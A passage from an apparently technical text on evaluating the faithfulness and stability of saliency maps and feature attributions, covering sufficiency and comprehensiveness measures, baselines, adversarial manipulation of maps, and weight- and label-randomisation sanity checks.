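An explanation that selects only A has a sufficiency of 0.4, because A alone gives a score of 0.6. Its comprehensiveness is 0, because B keeps the score at 1 when A is removed. An explanation that selects only C has a sufficiency of 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4. A is therefore the better explanation by sufficiency, where lower is better, and C is the better one by comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Both measures are correct, because A alone supports more of the score than C alone does, but C is the only part that nothing else can replace.

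Selecting two parts doesn't remove the conflict. A and C together have a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4, while A and B together have a sufficiency of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0.6. Selecting everything gives the best value on both measures, but such an explanation is useless.

To see what gradient methods would show, let each part vary from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) and write the score as

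S = 0.6 × (A + B − AB) + 0.4 × C

This agrees with the original rule whenever each part is fully present or absent. The slope for A is 0.6 × (1 − B), which is 0 at the input and averages 0.3 along the straight path from a baseline of zero.

| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope (plain gradient) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Share of the score (Integrated Gradients) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Score with only this part present | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
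| Drop in score without this part | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Integrated Gradients ranks C first, although A or B alone would give a higher score than C alone. A sufficiency test would count this against the map, even though the map divides the score exactly as the method's definition requires. The slopes match the drops only because this score changes linearly when one part varies. They differ in the saturation example from the first section, where the slope at x = 2 was 0 but removing the input lowers the output from 1 to 0.

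Which of the two maps has the lower infidelity depends on how the tester changes the input. If the tester removes one part at a time, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0 and Integrated Gradients has 0.06. If the tester removes all three parts at once, the gradient has 0.36 and Integrated Gradients has 0. An infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report describes the changes.

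The conflict does not depend on this rule. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, built a model with four input parts and compared three sets of attributions for one prediction. One set exactly predicted how much the score would drop when each part was removed on its own, so its infidelity was zero, but it came last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Those two criteria also ranked the other two sets differently. Adding a part never lowers this model's score, so the criteria can conflict even when a model does not behave erratically.

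Real classifiers show the same pattern. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, gradient rankings beat random rankings on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but on sufficiency in only four. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the gradient scored 0.024 on comprehensiveness against 0.000 for random rankings, but 0.031 against 0.005 on sufficiency, where lower is better. The gradient may have found words that mattered but could not support the answer alone. The classifier may also have responded oddly to fragments of text, a problem that affects any test based on removal.

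One option is to require both properties. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines sufficiency and necessity in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Applying this to the retained score and the drop after removal in the example gives A a score of 0 and C a score of 0.4. This produces a single ranking, but it penalises A even when the user only wanted evidence sufficient to support most of the score.

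Another response is to change the units by counting A and B as one part. That part has a sufficiency of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0.6, against 0.6 and 0.4 for C, so both measures now favour the same explanation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) advocates grouped attributions because ordinary ones can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. Finding the right groups is difficult, especially when a group is split between an image and the accompanying text.

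### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in a common form to find out where they differ. Each measure combines three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to aggregate the results. Five of the eight show the range:

| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts as agreement | Aggregation |
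|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Attributions predict the change in score | Mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of parts replaced by a baseline | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected parts removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only selected parts kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
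| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked parts | The score moves in either direction | Mean |

Small differences in these choices can reverse the result of a test. If altering the top-ranked part raises the score by 0.3, the explanation does worse on a measure of how far the score drops, but better on a measure of how far it moves in either direction. Deletion and insertion curves, covered in a later section, take the same form but use many comparisons instead of one.

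Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why the measures might disagree: researchers might have conflicting ideas of what faithfulness is, measure the same quantity with different errors, or share a requirement that leaves important details open. They argue for the third and call faithfulness "incompletely specified". To judge whether a map is accurate, we need to know what it claims, and a highlighted region does not determine that. The A-or-B example supports their view over measurement error, because the measures still disagree even though every number in the example is exact.

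The researchers' case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. The common form admits only measures that compare the model's scores on original and altered inputs. It therefore excludes from the start the view that a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation, and the eight measures agree partly because of how the researchers chose them. They mention this rival view and limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation they studied. Their point that accuracy requires a definite claim does not depend on the eight measures.

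### Reasons for refusing credit

If faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, the rest must come from the setting in which the explanation is used. Shanklin and colleagues tested this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB does not require a fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help.

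Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues showed that this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation, which let them examine its implicit choices.

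They found that a reference profile close to the approval line is justified in this setting. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the approval standard is the natural comparison. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Notices are also supposed to help applicants see where they fell short, and if the reference is a much stronger profile, the largest gap could be in a factor where the applicant already meets the standard. The bank's procedure allows a reference near the line, but its illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

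How to treat joint effects remained open. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

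Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as in the earlier A-or-B structure, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor receives any credit. The rules do not determine which kind of case should decide the ranking. In the four-factor example, a notice could avoid the problem by listing all four factors, but real applications can have more adverse factors than a useful notice can include.

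Shanklin and colleagues also left two of their three choices to later work, namely what counts as agreement and how to aggregate. The case therefore shows that a purpose can narrow the options, but it did so only partly, and in a setting with unusually detailed rules. A hospital that wants to use saliency maps would have to do much of this reasoning itself.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot guarantee

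*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for some claims, attribution methods that are complete and linear provide no guarantee. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

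The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide. Roughly, the class must let a model's behaviour change near the input, with compensating changes elsewhere that keep the attributions the same. Someone who sees only the attributions may then do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the input.

Two models with one input each show how this happens, using a baseline of 0 and an input value of 1. The first model outputs the input itself, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both models, because the attribution must equal the difference between the outputs at the baseline and the input. But increasing the input slightly from 1 raises the first model's output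 and lowers the second's. A positive attribution therefore does not establish that increasing a feature would raise the score.

A zero attribution can also mislead. The model |2z − 1| outputs 1 at both the baseline z = 0 and the input z = 1, so the input's attribution is 0, even though the output has a slope of 2 at z = 1. A user who concluded that the model ignores this input would be wrong. The same can happen in any model that adds up a separate term for each input, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP then give each input the change in its own term. Such errors matter when a developer is checking that a network doesn't use an irrelevant feature, or when a refused applicant wants to know what to change.

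The result does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. By definition, the gradient correctly describes the model's local behaviour for small enough changes, although the rapid changes in slope that Smilkov and colleagues observed can make "small enough" very small. The result also does not apply to linear models, because their slopes are the same everywhere, or to making the changes of interest and running the model each time. If at least 5% of the possible changes would reverse the answer, 100 random trials would miss all of them at most about 0.6% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely because repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform more complex attribution methods.

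Integrated Gradients by definition divides the change in a model's output from a baseline among the input features. That division remains valid under the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee correct predictions about what would happen if the input changed slightly. The theorem is about guarantees across a class of models, so attributions may still be informative about a particular network that is known to behave smoothly.

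Rankings have a separate limit, because *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs carry overlapping information. If one accurate model relies more on input A and an equally accurate one relies more on input B, a ranking that is the same for both and puts one input above the other is wrong about one of the models. This matters to users who want a map to describe the evidence in general, because a faithful map describes only the model they tested.

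### Whether faithfulness measures are too unreliable to use

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, reached the harsher conclusion that current measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They trained decision trees on images of simple shapes. Each tree reached its answer through a series of yes-or-no checks on single pixels, and their reference explanation highlighted the pixels it had checked. They considered this explanation perfect and expected every measure to give it a perfect score.

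None did. On shapes against a black background, faithfulness correlation averaged 0.79 and the related faithfulness estimate averaged 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Region perturbation, which removes the highest-ranked areas step by step, averaged only 0.22. Infidelity averaged 6 but ranged from 0 to 481 across images. Against textured backgrounds, the two correlation measures fell to 0.30 and 0.49, and average infidelity rose to 86 million. Region perturbation was nearly unchanged at 0.23.

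These results are less damaging than they look, because which explanation counts as "perfect" depends on what it is supposed to show. A tree might compute the A-or-B score by checking A first and checking B only if A is absent. Given an input with all three parts, it would check A and C but not B. The reference explanation would then be A and C, with a comprehensiveness of 0.4. Removing A and B lowers the tree's output more, so that pair has a comprehensiveness of 0.6. Both values are correct, because comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing parts, not which parts the tree checked.

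The metrics' scales raise a similar problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weighted the pixels by an impurity criterion, which describes how well a check sorts the training data. Infidelity measures how poorly attributions predict changes in the output, so a high value is unsurprising even if the map highlights exactly the right pixels. Region perturbation averages drops in the score, so its best possible value depends on how far the model's output can fall and need not be 1.

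Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the sharp decline on textured backgrounds to altered images that resemble nothing in the training data, and choosing a clearer claim does not make such images more natural. A measure's score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 by making the classifier respond differently to shortened texts, without changing any prediction or explanation on the original reviews.

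Shanklin and colleagues are right that much of the disagreement comes from testing different claims, and that a concrete purpose can rule out some of those claims. But a measure that matches the purpose can still give a misleading number. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give good reason not to accept a single score as proof of faithfulness, but their experiment does not justify abandoning tests when the claim they check and the way they alter inputs suit the intended use.

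Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several measures together with their disagreements. This is more informative than averaging them into one ranking, provided that each score is reported with the claim it tests. For the X-ray, one testable claim is that replacing the highlighted patch with typical healthy tissue lowers the "pneumonia" logit more than replacing any other patch of the same size. This wording specifies the output, the replacement and the comparison, and the claim is false if replacing another patch of that size lowers the logit at least as much.

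## Fixing the settings and checking that the map is stable

Two people who run Integrated Gradients on the same X-ray can get different maps because they chose different outputs, baselines or ways of merging colours. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that many explainers are highly sensitive to such settings, and that changing only the random seed can change the explanation. The average accuracy scores that papers usually report did not reveal this sensitivity. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, identify the choice of output and the processing of the finished map as two confounding factors in comparisons between explainers. Evaluators should therefore fix the settings before they look at any maps, so that they cannot keep adjusting them until the map covers the region they expected.

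### Which output to explain

The usual reason for computing a saliency map from a logit rather than a probability is that other classes' scores do not affect the logit. However, Srinivas and Fleuret showed that logit maps can change while the probabilities stay the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM by altering a network without changing its probabilities. The logit maps were strongly distorted, while the probability maps stayed the same.

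Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the two gradients are related:

∂pᵢ/∂x = pᵢ × ( ∂Sᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂Sⱼ/∂x )

The bracket is the slope for class i minus the average slope of all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a network gives "boxer" and "bulldog" 50% each. At a pixel on the fur, both logits have a slope of 4. At a pixel on the muzzle, the slope is 2 for "boxer" and 0 for "bulldog". The logit map for "boxer" gives the fur 4 and the muzzle 2. The probability map gives the fur 0, because it supports both classes equally, and the muzzle 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Unlike the logit map, which shows whatever supports "boxer", the probability map shows what supports it over the alternatives.

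Computing the map from the target class's probability brings all classes into it. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before the final ReLU, Grad-CAM's probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's map and each other class's map. For a claim about one particular alternative, the difference between the two classes' logits is more direct.

The drawback of probabilities is that they saturate. With two classes, the probability gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the logit gradients, and this factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. In a plain gradient map, the factor shrinks every pixel equally, so the rescaled map stays the same until rounding errors become significant. In Integrated Gradients, the factor varies along the path and gives most weight to points where p is near 0.5. Lerma and Lucas recommend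 logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for Integrated Gradients. They also suggest the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient is the probability gradient divided by p, which explains why they saw almost no difference between the probability and its logarithm with Grad-CAM.

### Signs and colours

A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel lowers the score. Taking absolute values discards this direction, which is acceptable if the claim is only about how sensitive the output is. Signs are necessary when the map must separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. They are also necessary for completeness, which requires the contributions to sum to the change in the score. For example, contributions of 3 and −2 account for a change of 1, but their absolute values sum to 5.

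Each pixel of a colour photograph has three attributions, and the rule for merging them can change the ranking. Take pixel A with (0.9, −0.8, 0) and pixel B with (0.6, 0.6, 0.6):

| Rule | A | B | What the result measures for a plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 0.9 | 0.6 | The strongest effect of changing one colour |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.7 | 1.8 | The strongest effect of changing all three, each in either direction |
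| Signed sum | 0.1 | 1.8 | The effect of brightening all three equally |

For Integrated Gradients, only the signed sum preserves completeness. Text models raise the same issue because they represent each word as a list of numbers, each with its own attribution. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) added up the signed attributions for each word and noted that positive and negative values cancel. This cancellation also affects the randomisation results in the next section.

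### The baseline and the completeness check

With a black baseline, a black pixel is at zero distance from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives it zero however much it matters. Suppose that black is 0, white is 1, and a network looks for a dark spot beside a bright one:

S = 4 × (1 − x₁) + x₂

For an image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the score is 5, and the dark pixel supplies most of it.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Attribution of dark pixel | Attribution of bright pixel | Sum | Change in score |
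|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A black baseline suits images in which darkness means that nothing is there, such as white digits on a black background. It suits chest X-rays poorly, because air appears dark and a dark area can be a finding. White hides bright pixels just as black hides dark ones, and grey hides mid-grey ones. Averaging over several baselines avoids hiding any shade completely, but the map then no longer shows a comparison with a single baseline. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare the map with a version that omits the multiplication. In the example, that version gives −4 and 1 for every baseline, so the dark pixel reappears, though the attributions no longer sum to the change in score.

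The completeness check compares the last two columns of the table, which differ slightly because the integration uses a finite number of steps. *Stress-Testing Saliency Maps Before Clinical Deployment*, a teaching notebook for students of medical imaging, reports a gap of 0.069 with 32 steps on one X-ray. Such a gap is negligible if the logit changed by 10 but serious if it changed by 0.2, so users should report it as a share of the total change. If it exceeds the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aim for, users should increase the number of steps. Networks with rapidly changing slopes need more steps, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues found after scrambling a network's weights. If more steps do not shrink the gap, the user may have compared the sum of the attributions with the wrong output or baseline.

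Passing the check shows little more than that the arithmetic is correct. All three baselines in the table pass, including the one that assigns zero to the most important pixel. Even a meaningless map can pass if every pixel but one is given a random number and the last is set to make the total right.

### Smoothing noise and the Grad-CAM layer

More noise in SmoothGrad gives a steadier map, but the map then describes a wider neighbourhood of the image. More samples reduce only the random variation between runs. This variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so going from 10 to 50 cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. Repeating the calculation with another seed shows whether the remaining variation matters. The order of averaging and taking absolute values also affects the map. If a pixel's slope is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, averaging first gives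 0, while taking absolute values first, as the notebook does, gives 3.

The main setting for Grad-CAM is the layer, and the coarse grid of a late layer can miss small details. In the notebook, an X-ray classifier was trained on images with a small bright square in a corner that indicated the diagnosis. On one image, covering the square lowered the probability of pneumonia from almost 100% to 40%. Integrated Gradients placed 57% of its attribution on the square, while Grad-CAM placed 2%, close to the square's 1.6% share of the image area. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but if the layer is too early, the map can lose its connection to the class. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and checked whether the map for one class fell on the right photograph. Grad-CAM and its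 relatives did worse than chance at the input layer, but Grad-CAM was among the best methods at the final layer.

### A shift that the network cancels

Once the settings are fixed, an evaluator can check whether the map changes when nothing relevant has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, designed a test in which the network provably behaves the same before and after. They added a constant m to every input and adjusted the first layer's constant term b to cancel it:

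w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

For example, let w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the unit computes 2. If we subtract 1 from both inputs and raise b to 1 to compensate, the input becomes (0, −1) and the unit still computes 2. The gradient is (2, −1) in both cases, but gradient times input changes from (2, 0) to (0, 1), which moves all the importance from the first input to the second.

The researchers ran the test on a network with three layers of 1,024 units that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version of the network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took values from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in each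 version. SmoothGrad's maps were identical only when those of the method it averaged were.

The all-zero baseline fails because zero means black in one version and white in the other. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checked pattern to the inputs, and Integrated Gradients then failed with both baselines. Here too, adding the same pattern to the baseline would have left the map unchanged, because the slopes and distances would have stayed the same. The failures therefore come more from how people specify baselines than from the formula. Users should define the baseline as a picture and prepare it in the same way as the input. In the notebook, for instance, pixel values run from −1 to 1, so an array of zeros is grey.

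### Small changes that keep the prediction

Another kind of test alters the image slightly and compares the maps from before and after. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used 512 photographs that a network classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. The network predicted the same class, and its confidence barely changed. Yet on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the map came from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. Changes designed to disrupt the map had a much larger effect, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disrupt.

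The 30% figure overstates how different the maps looked after random changes, because it measures overlap between exact pixels, and a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The result weakens claims about individual pixels more than claims about regions.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that the regions a map highlights can also be changed deliberately. They altered photographs so that each one's map closely resembled the map of an unrelated photograph. They tested six explainers, including Guided Backpropagation and LRP, on 100 images each. The alterations were hardly visible, every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. Checking that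 the prediction is normal therefore does not show whether the map has been manipulated.

The reason is geometric. All inputs with the same score form a surface, much as all points at the same height form a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface is nearly flat, moving along it hardly turns the gradient. If it curves sharply, a short move turns the gradient a long way while the score stays constant. On a circle with a radius of 100, moving 1 unit along the edge turns the perpendicular by 0.6 degrees, but on a circle with a radius of 1 it turns it by 57 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for smooth networks:

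change in gradient direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface

In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore propose computing the map with a rounded version of the ReLU, softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz)), where a smaller β gives a gentler bend. Values of β around 1 made the maps much harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but it needs a backward pass for each noisy copy of the input, while the softplus method needs only one. However, the steadier map describes a modified network. For example, at z = 0 and β = 1, the rounded unit outputs 0.69 instead of 0.

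### Whether the explainer or the model is unstable

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that their results do not show the explanation methods to be broken. If the network's sensitivity differs at a neighbouring input, the plain gradient map should differ too. For example, a model that outputs the larger of two numbers has gradient (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). Both maps are correct, although one is the reverse of the other and the output is 1 at both points.

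An evaluator can separate the two cases by measuring the model's response directly. In this example, raising the first number by 0.005 raises the output by 0.005 at the first point and leaves it unchanged at the second, which matches the two maps. If the maps differ but each matches the model's response at its own input, the model is unstable and the maps are faithful to it, whereas if the model responds the same way at both inputs, the explainer or its settings are at fault. The shift test is a clear example of the second case, because its two networks are built to respond identically. The comparison has to match what the explainer measures, so for Integrated Gradients it means checking the contributions relative to the baseline.

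Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, offer a different way to separate the explainer's effect from the model's. They compare maps only between inputs for which the predicted class has similar logits, and they train a generator for each image to produce such inputs. They tested this on accurate and poorly trained versions of networks for digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. Their measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both versions. An older sensitivity measure did not, placing Integrated Gradients last on the accurate photograph network and fourth on the poor one.

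The new ranking depends less on how well the network was trained, but similar logits do not guarantee similar behaviour, as the larger-of-two-numbers model shows. The researchers also allowed the logit to differ by up to 5, which can multiply the odds of a class by about 148. In one of their examples of an ordinary noise test, barely visible noise made the network misclassify about half the copies, so evaluators need to check every copy's prediction and discard the copies where it changed.

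Even an untroubled stability score is weak evidence of faithfulness. A common measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest distance between the original map and the map of any nearby input:

max-sensitivity = max over nearby x′ of ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖

A map that never changes scores zero, the best possible score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured 0.29 for Integrated Gradients on a trained image network and 0.32 after scrambling all its layers, so the score barely changed even though the network had lost everything it had learned. In the experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but had the lowest fidelity, measured as the correlation between attributions and the effect of removing pixels.

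### Recent stability results

Anani and colleagues computed guarantees for individual pixels. They made maps for 100 noisy copies of an image, marked the top-ranked pixels in each map as important and the rest as unimportant, and certified a pixel if its label was consistent enough across the copies. With high statistical confidence, a certified pixel keeps its label in the combined map under any change to the image below a fixed overall size. They applied this to 12 explainers and five networks. In the detailed results for an 18-layer residual network, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels at the input layer. LRP had far more, as did RISE, which scores pixels by covering random parts of the image.

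A low rate does not prove that tiny changes would alter the map, because the noise in the procedure was much larger than the changes it guarantees against. A high rate can also be misleading. At the final layer, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation were the most stable methods, but they produced nearly constant grid patterns and found the right photograph no more often than chance.

Other recent work changes the network's training rather than the explainer. Adversarial training teaches a network on images altered to mislead it. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that it made maps sparser and steadier under input noise. But it worsened relative output stability, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits (lower is better). For the plain gradient on small photographs, this ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55, and accuracy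 on ordinary images fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps lowered the ratio only to 2.54 on the photographs, but from 13.12 to 11.77 on images of clothing. The apparent loss of stability may partly come from the ratio itself. If training halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the logits to a third, the ratio rises even though the map has become steadier.

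*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) reports steadier gradient maps from raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training update moves the weights. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions about training, that a larger rate favours networks whose output curves less as the input changes. Experiments supported this, and the change added almost no computation. The explanation method stayed the same, so part of the instability must have come from the network. The benefit often did not extend to maps built from a transformer's attention values. In that case, a larger rate lets attention concentrate on fewer patches, so a small change in the image can redirect more of it.

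## Testing whether the map depends on what the model learned

A map can be stable because it does not depend on the network. An edge detector, for example, draws the same outlines whichever network is being explained. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this fault. Both destroy what the network has learned, one by scrambling its weights and the other by training it on wrong labels, and then check whether the map changes.

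### The two procedures and their results

The weight test needs only a trained network and some images:

1. Compute a map for each image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers.
3. Compute the maps again for the same classes and measure how similar they are to the originals.
4. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

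In a second version, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of one layer at a time and left the other layers trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. They drew the new weights from a narrow bell curve around zero, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

In the label test, the tester shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8, and trains a new network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than chance on new images. The tester then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If maps of CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

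For photographs, the researchers used Inception v3, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet, and scrambled its weights in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label results come from these smaller networks.

They compared maps using Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order in which they rank the pixels. They computed it once on signed values and once on absolute values. For photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and pattern patch by patch, and a correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures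 were within 0.002 of zero.

| Explainer | After scrambling the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Object stays visible, but the signed ranking collapses | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |

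Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Backpropagation's failure is consistent with a proof by Nie and colleagues that the method approximately recovers the input image. The method also failed on medical images. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, its map looked virtually the same after researchers randomised every weight.

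The result for Grad-CAM is less certain than it appears in the table, because its SSIM on the photographs stayed near the top of the range, as it did for the two methods that failed.

The similarity measures gave conflicting results for Integrated Gradients. In a photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Multiplying by the input preserves the bird's shape, but the signs now come from the randomized network's gradient.

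### Signs and shared zeros

An early version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that networks with random weights give explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the numerical similarity for Integrated Gradients on digit images to two choices in the analysis.

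One choice was to compare absolute values. The other was to include pixels that had to be zero in both maps. With a black baseline, these are the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Suppose that a share q of the pixels is zero in both maps and that the other values are positive and unrelated. The zeros tie for the lowest ranks in both maps and everything else ranks above them, so the maps agree on a large part of the order. The correlation of the ranks works out to about

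rank correlation = 3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

This is 0.86 for q = 0.5 and 0.98 for q = 0.8, even though the two maps share only the black background.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply after they scrambled the output layer and then levelled off near 0.4. They also multiplied the same images by pairs of random vectors, and the products had an average correlation of 0.424. The image alone therefore produces about as much similarity as remained after scrambling. With signs restored, the correlation fell to 0.0 even with the black pixels included.

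The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports signed results, so the two groups agree on the numbers. They disagree about what matters to someone looking at the map. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative values separately, and accept that maps need to be displayed better. Sundararajan and Taly also state that they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy.

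Shared zeros are a weaker explanation for the photographs, where far fewer pixels match the baseline exactly. The main cause there is probably the multiplication by the input. The right comparison depends on what the map is meant to show. If it is meant to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, the signed result is the relevant one. If users will see only bright and dark regions, the test should compare those regions and exclude the pixels that are zero by construction.

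### When the right map is an outline of the object

A digit image contains one object on an empty background. A map of a well-trained network should highlight the digit, but a map of a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that when the map doesn't change in such cases, the reason may be the task and not a fault in the explainer. The same concern applies to ImageNet, since many of its photographs show one centred object.

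In statistical terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training on a map M as an average over tasks t from which the image x could have come:

effect(x) = Σₜ Pr(t | x) × [M(x, network trained on t) − M(x, random network)]

The original experiments used one ordinary task per dataset. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which a saliency map that outlined everything in the image would be wrong. In one, a network had to detect whether a digit was missing its bottom half. In another, digits appeared with a rectangle, a circle or no added shape. One network learned to classify the digit and a second learned to classify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. A third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso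 determined the label. An 18-layer residual network reached about 77% accuracy on it.

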